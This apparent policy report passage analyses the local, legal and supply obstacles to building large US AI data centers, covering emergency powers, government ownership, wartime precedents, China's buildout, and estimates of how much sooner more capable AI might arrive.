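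The November election gave opponents more influence. Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, Alaska's incoming governor, campaigned for a moratorium on all new data centers until the state has rules for them. Mary Peltola, the incoming senator, wants local communities to have a say. Experts interviewed in *Alaska could become more unwelcoming of data centers* (Edwards, 2026) expect the governor to have more direct power. He can tighten the review of remaining permits, freeze new leases of state land and appoint regulators who make data centers pay for grid upgrades. Peltola can question the Pentagon's leases and press for longer environmental reviews. Neither can simply reverse an approval a developer already has.

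These powers threaten Project Aaka more than Eielson. Aaka is on state land and needs a state lease, so a freeze could stop it even though it would generate all its own electricity. At Eielson the governor can't withhold the land and has to rely on permits and energy supply, though energy supply may be enough to stop the project. A former state utility regulator told ArcaMax that any large data center would struggle to find fuel for its electricity, and that the power industry around Anchorage was already "in a world of hurt".

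### San Diego and the Navy's land

The Navy wants to redevelop the 70-acre San Diego campus of its information warfare command, NAVWAR. Under the plan the U.S. Navy describes, a developer would build new facilities for the command and in return could put housing, shops, offices and perhaps a transit center on the rest of the site. In October 2026 the development team acknowledged that it was also considering a data center, according to *San Diego lawmakers oppose data center concept at NAVWAR campus* (Bowen, 2026).

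On 27 October the city council voted unanimously to pause the permitting, approval and development of data centers within city limits for 45 days. The pause ends in mid-December, but the council can extend it for another 20 months (Sitton, 2026, *City council unanimously pauses data center construction*). The city was also preparing a longer ban, but *Trump Wants Data Centers on Federal Property Like NAVWAR Site* (Elmer, 2026) describes City Hall as nearly powerless to stop a data center on the Navy's property.

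That view is probably right about zoning but too pessimistic about the project as a whole. The Navy must finish an environmental impact statement before work begins, and may need to add to its analysis if a data center replaces the housing it originally described. The developer also needs customers, lenders and city services for the rest of a mixed neighborhood, so it has good reason to avoid a long fight with the council.

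The moratorium's main legal effect is on projects other than the one that worried the council. The council could not control that project, so it paused all the private ones that it could control. Other cities in San Diego County have also adopted bans and moratoriums (Goldwasser, 2026, *San Diego cities push back on data centers*).

### What opponents can still control

Federal support for a campus leaves most of the systems around it in state and local hands:

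| What the campus needs | Who controls it | What opponents can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access roads | County, city or state | Refuse or delay new connections | Existing roads may be enough |
| Water | State and local water agencies | Oppose new water rights or connections | The campus can recycle water or use dry cooling |
| New power lines | Usually the state | Contest the route | Some old industrial sites already have lines |
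| Gas | State for local lines, FERC for interstate ones | Contest permits and routes | A federal certificate overrides local zoning |
| Electricity service and rates | State utility commission | Demand large deposits and minimum payments | The campus can generate its own power |
| Air and water permits | Usually state agencies | Challenge a permit or its conditions | The agency must follow the law |

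A state can stop a federally approved project by refusing a single permit. FERC approved the Constitution gas pipeline in 2014, but in 2016 New York refused a water quality certificate that the federal Clean Water Act required. The developer abandoned the project in 2020. In 2026 DOE awarded $42 million for the same pipeline, which could help pay for it but doesn't replace any state approval it still needs.

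The Army seems to have anticipated some of these problems. In its November offer of land at nine bases, it tells developers to avoid aquifers and look first at sources such as reused industrial water. Doing so would address the most common objection to a desert campus before a state water agency had to rule on it.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

The administration has also tried to win consent. In March 2026, at President Trump's request, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Oracle, OpenAI and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They promised to:

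- build, bring or buy new power supplies for their data centers;
- pay for all the new power lines and other delivery equipment they require;
- negotiate separate electricity rates;
- invest in local jobs and training;
- work with grid operators on reliability.

The Department of Energy's website describes these as requirements, but the pledge is voluntary. A customer whose bill goes up can't sue Microsoft for breaking it. The pledge becomes enforceable only when a state commission writes it into a utility's rates or the company signs a contract. Ohio's commission wrote such a rule into one large utility's rates in 2025. The utility's new data center customers must pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years.

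The first promise matters because a campus can raise other customers' bills even if it pays for its own power line. Suppose a campus spends $400 million on its line but buys electricity from existing plants, and the extra demand raises the wholesale price by $3 per megawatt-hour. If the region's other customers use 100 million megawatt-hours a year, they pay $300 million more every year. New supply prevents this only if it starts running at about the same time as the campus, which is difficult when turbines take years to arrive.

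So far the pledge has not won much consent. In the months after the companies signed it, opposition rose by 12 points in Annenberg's surveys and by about 20 in Heatmap's. Opposition might have risen faster without the pledge, and few people have seen the effect on their bills yet. But the pledge does not cover noise, water, farmland or secret negotiations, so even a company that kept every promise would leave many objections unanswered.

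### Would an override save time?

A federal override would help most where a campus already has power and equipment and lacks only local zoning approval. It might save such a project, but it wouldn't speed up one that is still waiting years for a substation.

Past overrides have a mixed record. Federal certificates have allowed companies to build interstate gas pipelines for decades despite local objections. Overrides have worked much less well for electric transmission lines. In 2005, Congress gave FERC backup power to approve certain lines, partly for cases where states withheld approval, but FERC issued no permits under it in the next two decades. The most extreme case is the nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain. Congress overrode Nevada's formal veto in 2002, but the state continued to fight the project in court and denied it water. Washington cut off the money around 2010, when Nevada's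 senior senator was leading the Senate, and the site has never received any waste.

A data center is far less frightening than a nuclear waste dump and needs only a few years of cooperation, but early signs suggest that federal pressure spreads the conflict. The Navy site in San Diego led to a citywide pause, and the bases in Alaska helped turn a local land dispute into a statewide issue. An administration that forced through five campuses this way could easily lose more than five elsewhere, as other states and counties acted in advance to block them.

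Buying local consent is probably faster for a company that can afford it. A $20 billion campus financed at 8% costs about $133 million in interest for each month it stands idle. A developer could spend that much on a wide buffer of empty land, a water recycling plant and a large contribution to local schools, and publish the terms before the county votes.

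## Would a government-owned project be built faster?

In peacetime, a government-owned AI campus would probably take longer to build than a private one, even though a federal agency could condemn land and ignore local zoning. The agency would first need money from Congress. It would then have to follow federal contracting rules, complete an environmental review and wait for transformers from the same factories that supply private developers. During the Second World War, the government built dams and nuclear plants in a year or two, after Congress had removed most of these obstacles. China builds power plants and data centers quickly, but much of its AI computing capacity sits idle.

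### What ownership changes

The federal government can help a company build on private land, or it can lease federal land to a company, as at Portsmouth. It can also own the campus and pay contractors to build and run it, as it does at most national laboratories.

| | Private project with federal help | Private tenant on federal land | Government-owned project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top (DX) priority rating | Possible if the Defense Department gives the program top priority | Same | Same, but easier to justify |
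| Power to condemn land | None, unless a law grants it | Has the site, but no power to take land for lines outside it | Yes, if Congress has let the agency acquire land for this purpose |
| Money | Private, plus any federal loans or grants | Mostly private | Appropriations from Congress |
| Federal contracting rules | Don't cover the company's own purchases | Usually a competition to choose the tenant | Cover design, construction and computers |
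| NEPA review | Often none | Usually, before the lease | Normally required |

Ownership makes the least difference to priority ratings. The Defense Department decides which programs get a DX rating, and the Columbia-class submarine program has one even though private shipyards build the submarines. A campus that worked mainly for the military could qualify regardless of who owned it.

Government ownership helps most with land. Any federal official authorized to acquire land for a purpose may condemn it, and the Justice Department must start the case within 30 days of the official's request. There is also a faster procedure, in which the government files a declaration, deposits its estimate of fair compensation with the court and becomes the owner at once. The two sides can argue about the price afterward. Before using this procedure, the head of the agency must believe that the final price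 will probably stay within any limit Congress has set, under the U.S. Code section *Irrevocable commitment of Federal Government to pay ultimate award when fixed*.

Private companies rarely have this option. Courts interpret their condemnation powers strictly, and the Congressional Research Service (2008) found no law that gave a purely private company the faster procedure. Some courts have nonetheless let pipeline builders onto the land early. The government's advantage is largest for a power line that crosses a hundred properties, since any one owner could delay it. It matters less for the campus, because a developer can usually buy other land if an owner won't sell.

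The biggest disadvantage of government ownership is the wait for money. A company can approve a campus at one board meeting, but a federal agency that proposed one in December 2026 would normally ask for money in the budget for fiscal year 2028, which starts in October 2027. Congress often passes budgets late. Leasing the site to a company avoids that wait. At Portsmouth, SB Energy has promised to pay for faster cleanup of the site, and the Department of Energy expects $33.3 billion in Japanese funding for the gas plants.

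Contracting rules can cause even longer delays. Agencies must normally hold an open competition for a large contract, and losing bidders can challenge the result. In 2018 the Pentagon invited bids for JEDI, a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It chose Microsoft in October 2019, Amazon sued, and a judge halted the work in February 2020. The Pentagon canceled the contract in July 2021, three years after inviting bids. Agencies can limit competition when a need is urgent, but poor planning is not a legal justification for doing so.

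Government ownership can also trigger an environmental review that a private project would not have needed, because building the campus becomes a federal action. The December 2026 permitting law makes it less likely that a lawsuit would stop construction, but the agency still has to do the review.

### Taking control without Congress

A president who did not want to wait for Congress might consider taking over a company's campus or a transformer factory. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and less than two months later the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

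Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion became the standard test of presidential power. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *Supreme Court Opinions October Term 1951* summarizes his three categories:

1. The president acts with Congress's authorization, and his power is at its greatest.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the answer depends on events.
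3. The president acts against the expressed will of Congress, and his power is at its lowest.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category, because Congress had provided other ways to deal with strikes and shortages.

A seizure today would probably fall into the third category too. The Defense Production Act's requisition power, whose procedures Truman did not use, lapsed on 30 June 1953 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Government lawyers could argue that Congress did not forbid seizures by letting the power lapse, which would move the case into the second category. But Congress has renewed other parts of the Act many times without restoring that power, and a court would probably treat that as deliberate.

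A few narrower seizure laws remain in force. The Selective Service Act, for example, lets the president take over a factory that refuses a properly authorized order for goods exclusively for the armed forces, which would not include a transformer for a commercial campus.

Declaring an emergency under the National Emergencies Act would not let the president nationalize American companies, because no emergency statute grants that general power. The closest thing to an emergency building budget is the military construction law that Executive Order 14156 activated in January 2025. President Trump had used the same law in 2019 to move $3.6 billion from other military projects to a border wall. Congress voted twice to end that emergency, and he vetoed both resolutions. Congress later limited spending under the law to $100 million per emergency for projects inside the United States, which is about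 0.5% of the cost of a $20 billion campus.

Even a lawful seizure would be expensive. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation, normally the market value. A thousand acres of farmland at $15,000 an acre would cost $15 million, but a finished gigawatt campus would cost tens of billions. Under the Constitution, the government can spend only what Congress has appropriated, and the Antideficiency Act generally forbids officials to commit money they don't have. Taking a finished campus would also change only who used it, without adding computing capacity to the country.

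### What the tariff ruling adds

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows the president to "regulate" imports in an emergency, and President Trump used it to impose tariffs on nearly every country. On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that "regulate" does not include the power to tax.

The majority disagreed about the reason. Chief Justice Roberts relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to use clear wording when it gives the executive branch a power of vast economic importance. He wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes and quoted Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.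 The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) argues that the doctrine looks weaker after the ruling.

A seizure would be difficult for the president under either approach, so the split matters little here. The Defense Production Act lets him "allocate" materials, services and facilities. He could plausibly use that power to reserve part of a data center's computing time for defense, but it would be much harder to argue that "allocate" includes taking ownership.

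Courts might also stop a seizure sooner than they stopped the tariffs. The government collected more than $200 billion in tariffs before it lost. The steel companies won their first court ruling within three weeks, because the government had taken whole businesses from owners who could show immediate harm. The owners of seized AI companies would also be able to show immediate harm.

### Why wartime projects were fast

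Douglas Dam in Tennessee is one of the best examples of fast government construction. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, built it to supply electricity for making aluminum for aircraft. President Roosevelt signed the bill for the dam on 30 January 1942, and the first generator started on 1 March 1943. Construction took 12 months and 17 days, including a four-week delay from flooding, according to TVA's *What Democracy Can Do*.

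Crews worked around the clock, and more than 6,000 people were on the payroll by June 1942. But TVA also had an unusual head start because it had just finished nearby Cherokee Dam and could reuse the drawings, heavy equipment and experienced workers. It also installed a 30 MW generator already ordered for Cherokee, which made power available a year earlier than a new order would have. Much of the speed therefore came from redirecting equipment, as a priority rating does today. The generator's 30 MW is also only 3% of what a gigawatt campus needs.

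The emergency mainly removed a political obstacle. TVA had suggested a dam on the river in 1936, but the project stalled because it would flood good farmland and hurt the local canning industry. After Pearl Harbor, these objections no longer held the project up. The reservoir displaced 525 families, who had a few months to leave.

Some wartime dams went up in a year, but Fontana Dam, in the mountains of North Carolina, took about three. TVA estimates that round-the-clock work cut its construction time almost in half.

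The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, moved just as fast on a much larger scale. The Army chose the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee in September 1942. About 3,000 people had to leave, some with a few weeks' notice. Workers broke ground for the Y-12 uranium plant in February 1943 and started its first unit that November. The unit soon failed because its magnets short-circuited, and the Army had to send the magnets back for repair. At Hanford, in Washington state, the government displaced about 1,500 residents in 1943. The first large reactor started in September 1944, roughly a year after its construction began.

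These projects had legal advantages that no AI campus has today:

- Wartime laws allowed contracts without competitive bidding and made it easier to take land. Federal agencies must now normally give occupants at least 90 days' notice.
- NEPA and modern pollution laws did not exist. The Hanford cleanup continues more than 80 years later and will probably cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Congress provided about $2 billion for the bomb, although only a few members knew what it was for.
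- The project could use the top AAA priority grade when its contractors could not get materials any other way.

Priority did not solve every shortage. Y-12 needed huge electromagnets when copper was scarce, so the Army borrowed about 14,700 tons of silver from the Treasury for the windings. The government has no comparable stockpile of transformers.

The government owned these plants, but private companies such as DuPont and Tennessee Eastman built or ran them. How quickly they were built is better evidence that wartime law and unlimited money speed up construction than that government ownership does.

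### Federal projects since the war

Oak Ridge also has one of the slowest federal projects of recent decades, the Uranium Processing Facility, which is supposed to replace a 1940s building that makes parts for nuclear weapons. In 2018 the government expected it to cost $6.5 billion and be fully operational by 2026. The congressional auditor GAO (2025) found it nearly $4 billion over budget and eight years late. ENR reports that construction of the main building should now finish in January 2032, and that a court ordered the Department of Energy in 2019 to reconsider parts of the plan on environmental grounds.

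The project is unusual even for the agency that runs it. GAO counted $4.8 billion in overruns by June 2025 across the agency's major projects under construction, and two of this project's buildings account for about $3.8 billion of that. A plant that handles enriched uranium also needs safety systems that a data center doesn't.

The National Security Agency's data center in Utah is a fairer comparison. Contractors broke ground on the 65 MW site in January 2011 and planned to finish it in the fall of 2013, but repeated electrical failures delayed full operation into 2014. Private developers now plan to build campuses more than 15 times that size in about two years. The Utah project is too old and too secret to settle the question, but it doesn't suggest that the government builds data centers faster.

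### China's speed

China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, according to The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). The United States expected to add about 63 GW, according to an Energy Information Administration projection cited in *China Adds Power 7x More Than the US in 2025*. Most of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which produce power only part of the time, but its new coal and gas plants alone added about 93 GW, more than all planned US additions.

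Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026) reports that China had 4,160 GW of generating capacity at the end of October 2026, up 10.9% in a year. Capacity is growing faster than its use. Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026) reports that the average plant ran for the equivalent of 2,406 full-power hours in the first ten months of the year, 214 fewer than in the same period of 2025. Those 2,406 hours are about a third of the hours available.

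China is also building the grid to carry the power. S&P Global reports that China opened four ultra-high-voltage lines in 2025, raising its capacity to send electricity between provinces to 370 GW. State grid companies plan to invest more than $746 billion between 2026 and 2030.

That investment figure comes from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), which also finds that China routinely completes 100 MW data centers in under 12 months, often from factory-made modules. State-owned telecom companies hold about a third of the country's data center capacity. Local politics also help. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes Chinese towns competing for the kind of project that many American towns now reject.

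Even so, China has much less data center capacity than the United States. Everlyn and colleagues expect about 24 GW in China and 56 GW in the United States at the end of 2026. Their American figure is more than double Wood Mackenzie's, so the definitions clearly differ, but Everlyn and colleagues apply the same method to both countries. Part of the gap comes from spending. The largest American companies outspend their Chinese counterparts on AI infrastructure by about eight to one, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate cited in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma, 2026). Export controls also limit China's supply of advanced chips, so it can build a data center's shell and power supply quickly and still lack the computers to put inside.

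### Idle data centers in China

Since 2022, the Chinese government has encouraged companies to build data centers in western provinces, where land and renewable power are cheap. Local officials responded with subsidies and tax breaks. Many data centers were built before they had customers, partly because investors expected the government and state-owned companies to buy the capacity, according to W.Media's *China to build national cloud service to sell excess computing power*.

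The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* reports that some data centers in western China use only 20% to 30% of their capacity, against an official target of more than 60%. They lack fast network connections, skilled workers and nearby customers. President Xi Jinping has publicly asked whether every province needs to develop AI and computing power.

China's AI computing centers average about 30% use, according to an industry estimate cited in Huxiu's *中国AI算力建设面临有效供给不足与部分智算中心低利用率并存矛盾* (2026). At one western center, operators had filled less than half of the racks and used less than 30% of the installed servers' capacity. The widely repeated claim that 80% of Chinese data centers are idle is unreliable because, as the article notes, it mixes ordinary data centers with those built for AI.

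Chinese companies are short of advanced computing power. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) quotes a telecom executive who says that places with cheap electricity lack customers, and that electricity is short where the customers are. Software is another obstacle because much of the idle hardware uses Chinese chips that developers find harder to program than Nvidia's.

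A data center that opens earlier can still do less computing if customers use little of its capacity. Suppose one campus opens in month 12 and customers use 30% of its capacity, while another of the same size opens in month 24 and customers use 80%. By month 32, the second campus has done more computing in total.

### What the United States could copy

China's most useful lesson for the United States is to build power lines before every customer has signed up. Texas has done this with private utilities and ordinary courts. In 2008, its regulators chose routes for about 3,600 miles of new lines to windy areas where developers had not yet built most of the wind farms. Utilities finished the lines by early 2014, and customers across the Texas grid paid the cost of about $7 billion. A similar plan for data centers would take just as long and would need firm commitments from AI companies. Otherwise,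 households could pay for lines to data centers that were never built.

Standard designs would also transfer well. They helped TVA at Douglas Dam, help Chinese builders today, and require no emergency government powers. American companies can already build very quickly when a suitable building is available. xAI did so in 122 days.

China's control over the whole system is much harder to copy. Its government owns the main grid companies and can direct them to invest. In the United States, private utilities own most of the grid, state commissions decide what they may charge for, and landowners can go to court. Federal ownership of the campus would not remove these limits, because most of the lines and power plants would still belong to someone else.

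Federal ownership would make more sense for the electricity supply. TVA still serves nearly all of Tennessee and parts of six neighboring states. It can condemn land, set its rates without approval from a state utility commission, and borrow by selling bonds without annual appropriations. Congress could raise TVA's $30 billion debt limit and direct the agency to build power plants and lines for privately owned AI campuses. TVA would still have to complete NEPA reviews and wait for gas turbines, but it would not have to win a contracting dispute over the computers.

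## How much sooner would more capable AI arrive?

Emergency powers could let a single AI campus open up to about two years sooner, but a well-prepared company would usually gain less than a year and sometimes nothing. The most capable AI models would probably arrive only a month or two sooner, because chips, memory and skilled workers are scarce too. Even with the government's help, a campus that starts in December 2026 would open in mid-2029 at the earliest. The powers could help sooner at campuses that lack only a transformer or a grid connection.

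### Three model projects

Suppose three developers each start a 1 GW campus in December 2026. The durations below, in months, are assumptions based on the waits described earlier. "Limited help" means faster studies and reviews. "Full help" adds a priority rating that halves the wait for a transformer or turbine. No commercial AI campus is known to have received such a rating.

The first campus is on private land and takes all its power from the grid. It needs a new substation, and the utility orders the transformer only after finishing its study.

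| Private campus on the grid | No help | Limited help | Full help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezoning | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Construction and chip installation, after rezoning | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Grid study | 24 | 18 | 12 |
| Wait for the transformer, after the study | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Substation work, after delivery | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Building ready | Month 30 | Month 30 | Month 30 |
| Power ready | Month 60 | Month 54 | Month 33 |
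| **Opening** | **Month 60** | **Month 54** | **Month 33** |

The powers save 6 to 27 months in this example, but the developer could save most of that time without them by reserving a suitable transformer on the first day. The transformer would then arrive in month 30 and the campus would open in month 36. In that case, the powers would save between zero and six months. This smaller range is more realistic for large AI companies, which often reserve equipment early.

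The second campus has its own gas turbines and needs a short connection to an interstate pipeline.

| Private campus with on-site gas | No help | Limited help | Full help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezoning | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Construction and chip installation, after rezoning | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Air permit | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Pipeline review | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Pipeline construction, after the review | 12 | 12 | 12 |
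| Wait for turbines | 36 | 36 | 18 |
| Turbine installation, after permit and delivery | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Building ready | Month 30 | Month 30 | Month 30 |
| Gas ready | Month 24 | Month 13 | Month 13 |
| Turbines ready | Month 42 | Month 42 | Month 24 |
| **Opening** | **Month 42** | **Month 42** | **Month 30** |

With limited help, the developer gets its air permit in half the time and its pipeline review eleven months sooner, but the campus still opens in month 42 because the turbines don't arrive until month 36. Full help saves 12 months. A developer that already has turbines on order, or can use smaller engines, would open in month 30 without help, so full help would save it no time.

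The third campus is on a military base and must also have its own power plant. The developer orders turbines after it wins the competition for the lease, and gets its air permit while it waits for them.

| Campus on a military base | No help | Limited help | Full help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition for the lease | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Environmental review, after the competition | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Construction and chip installation, after the review | 24 | 24 | 24 |
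| Wait for turbines, after the competition | 36 | 36 | 18 |
| Turbine installation | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Building ready | Month 45 | Month 39 | Month 34 |
| Turbines ready | Month 51 | Month 51 | Month 33 |
| **Opening** | **Month 51** | **Month 51** | **Month 34** |

The powers save up to 17 months on the base, but the private gas campus still opens four months earlier with the same help. The base would open first only if it received a rating for its military purpose that the private campus could not get. In ChinaTalk's *Energy*, the think tank researcher Tim Fist has suggested using the Defense Production Act to speed up permits on federal land too. That would go beyond the Act's main powers, which concern orders and production rather than permits.

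### From months to computing power

Suppose electricity is the only limit on AI, and the computing power used to train frontier models grows by a factor of *g* each year. If every frontier campus opened *m* months sooner, the computing power available on a given date would rise by at most:

g^(m/12)

With *g* = 4 and *m* = 6, this is the square root of 4, so six months correspond to a doubling. The latest published estimate of *g* is higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that training compute has grown fivefold each year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. At that rate, six months correspond to a factor of 2.2, or between 2.0 and 2.4 across the range.

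The real gain is smaller, first because electricity accounts for only part of the fivefold growth. Some of the growth comes from longer training runs, which Epoch AI finds have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and some comes from better chips, with energy efficiency improving about 40% a year according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Opening a campus six months sooner does not lengthen training runs or improve the chips available at that point.

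| Growth included | Factor per year | Value of six months |
|---|---|---|
| All training compute | 5.0 | 2.2 times |
| Without longer runs | 3.6 | 1.9 times |
| Without longer runs or more efficient chips | 2.6 | 1.6 times |

The growth of individual sites points to a similar number. The power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, it grows 2.3-fold in a year and 1.5-fold in six months.

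The formula also assumes that every campus opens sooner, but the government can help only some of them. If American AI data centers draw 25 GW in late 2027, the middle of Epoch AI's projection, one extra gigawatt adds 4%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, so an extra gigawatt would add 17% to 20% to the capacity of whichever company got it. That advantage would end after six months, when the campus would have opened anyway.

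Only part of a new campus goes to training, because companies also need computers for research experiments and for inference, which means running finished models for customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) includes all three uses in its estimates of the largest developers' computing power. A company that doesn't have enough capacity for its paying customers may use a new campus mostly for inference.

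Frontier companies can also get more computing power without building new campuses, by outbidding other users. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Anthropic has since agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. This source of growth will run out. If the two largest labs started with 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled their share of chips in absolute terms each year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world builds chips and powers them, and a national electricity shortage would hurt them much more than it would today.

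### Did power or chips limit AI in 2026?

Early in the year, the evidence suggested that chips were the main constraint. C. C. Wei, the chief executive of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, had asked cloud companies about their electricity supply. They told him that they had started working on it five or six years earlier and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck", according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* also said that the main constraint had moved from data center power to chips, especially those made with TSMC's N3 process.

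Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March that he expected electricity to be manageable. Only three companies make the most efficient large gas turbines, but he counted 16 manufacturers of gas-fired generating equipment in total, including ship engines and converted aircraft engines. The alternatives cost more to run, but electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. If the price of power doubled, an hour on an Nvidia H100 would cost about $1.50 instead of $1.40. He expected about half of the capacity added by the end of the decade to come from generators at data centers.

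By October, the warnings were mostly about electricity and workers. Executives from NTT Data, Brookfield and Infosys named these as the main limits at a conference in New Delhi (Stan, 2026, *Data centre firms say the AI bottleneck is now power and labour*). Morgan Stanley's analysts wrote that manufacturers were making more chips than there were places to put them. They expected American developers to lack about a third of the electricity needed through 2028 to run the chips that the bank forecast would be sold. Bryant (2026) writes in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* that half of the large data center projects announced for 2026 had not broken ground. Nearly half of the 12 GW planned for the year faced delays or cancellation, according to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*.

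Some of these sources have a financial interest in the answer. Brookfield finances data centers, so it benefits when people think they are scarce. Wei's company sells the chips, though he was repeating what his customers' customers had told him. Delayed projects are also weak evidence of a power shortage, because some developers announce campuses they have little chance of building. Almost half of planned American capacity belongs to companies that have never built a data center, according to BloombergNEF figures that Bryant cites.

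The two accounts are compatible. The largest cloud companies had arranged their electricity years ahead and were short of chips, while many newer developers had neither power nor an experienced team. As chip production grew during the year, sites with power became harder to find. The two limits are close together, so if one is removed, the other soon takes effect.

Morgan Stanley's forecast puts a rough ceiling on what more electricity could achieve. If developers can power only 67 of every 100 chips, closing the whole gap would raise the number in use by a factor of 1.5. After that, there would be no more chips to switch on. The time this is worth depends on how fast computing power is growing:

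| Yearly growth in computing power | Closing the whole gap | Closing a quarter of it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times, as in frontier training | 3 months | 0.9 months |
| 3 times, as in the world's AI compute in 2025 | 4.4 months | 1.3 months |
| 2 times, if shortages slow growth | 7 months | 2 months |

At a generous guess, emergency powers could close a quarter of the gap by 2028, since most of them only reorder queues and new factories take about three years. That would bring more capable AI one to two months sooner. Companies would narrow the gap anyway by replacing old chips in existing data centers with more efficient ones, which leaves less for the government to add.

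### Limits that emergency powers can barely reach

**Advanced chips.** TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to Epoch AI. A priority rating could only change who gets the chips that reach the United States. Taking capacity from other products won't add much for long either. SemiAnalysis forecasts that AI could use 86% of TSMC's N3 capacity by 2027, leaving 14% for phones, computers and everything else, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*.

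AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor. Manufacturers must have it before they package the processor, at least eight weeks before shipment. The processor's silicon takes about 16 weeks to go from production to a finished product, so data centers would wait about that long for extra chips even if production increased immediately. South Korean companies make most high-bandwidth memory, and American priority ratings don't bind them. A factory for ordinary processors can't switch to memory quickly, because it would need different tools.

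**Skilled labor.** An American electrician now earns about $200,000, according to NTT Data's chief executive, and Bryant reports salaries of $750,000 for top electricians. The 1.2 GW Abilene campus had about 5,000 workers at its peak. At that rate, building 100 GW at once would take more than 400,000. The Defense Production Act does not allow ratings on employment contracts, so the government would have to rely on ordinary training and immigration policies. Patel called labor a "humongous constraint" but expected developers to reduce it by having Asian factories assemble whole rows of servers with their cooling and wiring. New tariffs or restrictions on foreign equipment could interfere with that.

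The evidence on whether financing limits AI compute is mixed. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identified nearly $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's expansion, much of it before the company's revenue surged. About $34.5 billion pays for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips, and $15.2 billion pays for data centers with 1.43 GW of computing hardware. Lenders charged 5.75% interest on the largest part, which Broadcom had promised to support, and 8.5% on a riskier part without that support.

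A federal guarantee could serve the same purpose as Broadcom's and lower the interest rate, but money was already available. But The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck, and Broadcom's chief executive said it might be. That may be true for smaller companies. The IMF has counted 14 circular deals since 2023, in which suppliers and investors fund AI companies that promise to buy from them. If lenders lost confidence in such deals, federal loans would matter much more, but taxpayers would take on the risk that private lenders had refused.

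### From computing power to capability

More computing power generally makes AI models better, but the relationship is loose. Epoch AI combines many tests into a capabilities index, whose top score has risen about 14 points a year since late 2024. Moving every campus forward by six months would add 7 points if all of that progress depended on power supply. The gain would probably be smaller, because some of the progress comes from better training methods and data.

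AI progress can speed up without faster growth in computing power. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speedup to help from AI, according to Globaia. But that help also uses computing power. If AI systems do more of the research, extra electricity can run more of them at once, so a new data center campus may become more valuable.

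The closest published estimate of how a delay affects capability concerns a pause in training. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security.

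The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the delay and estimated that it would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Research continues during the delay, so better methods can make up for much of the lost time.

Amodei, by contrast, called six weeks "very substantial" in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He was thinking about competition. American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic can lose its lead through a six-week delay even if the world gets the same capabilities only days later.

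The same ratio does not apply to electricity, so we can't conclude that six months of extra power are worth about eleven days. Anthropic's chips keep running during the pause and can be used for experiments and customers, whereas a lack of electricity leaves chips switched off, which slows research as well as training. The pause also affects one company for a few weeks, while a change in national power supply would affect many companies for years. The estimate shows that a delay to one stage of AI development can delay the final result by much less. Similarly, a faster permit may not open a campus any sooner.

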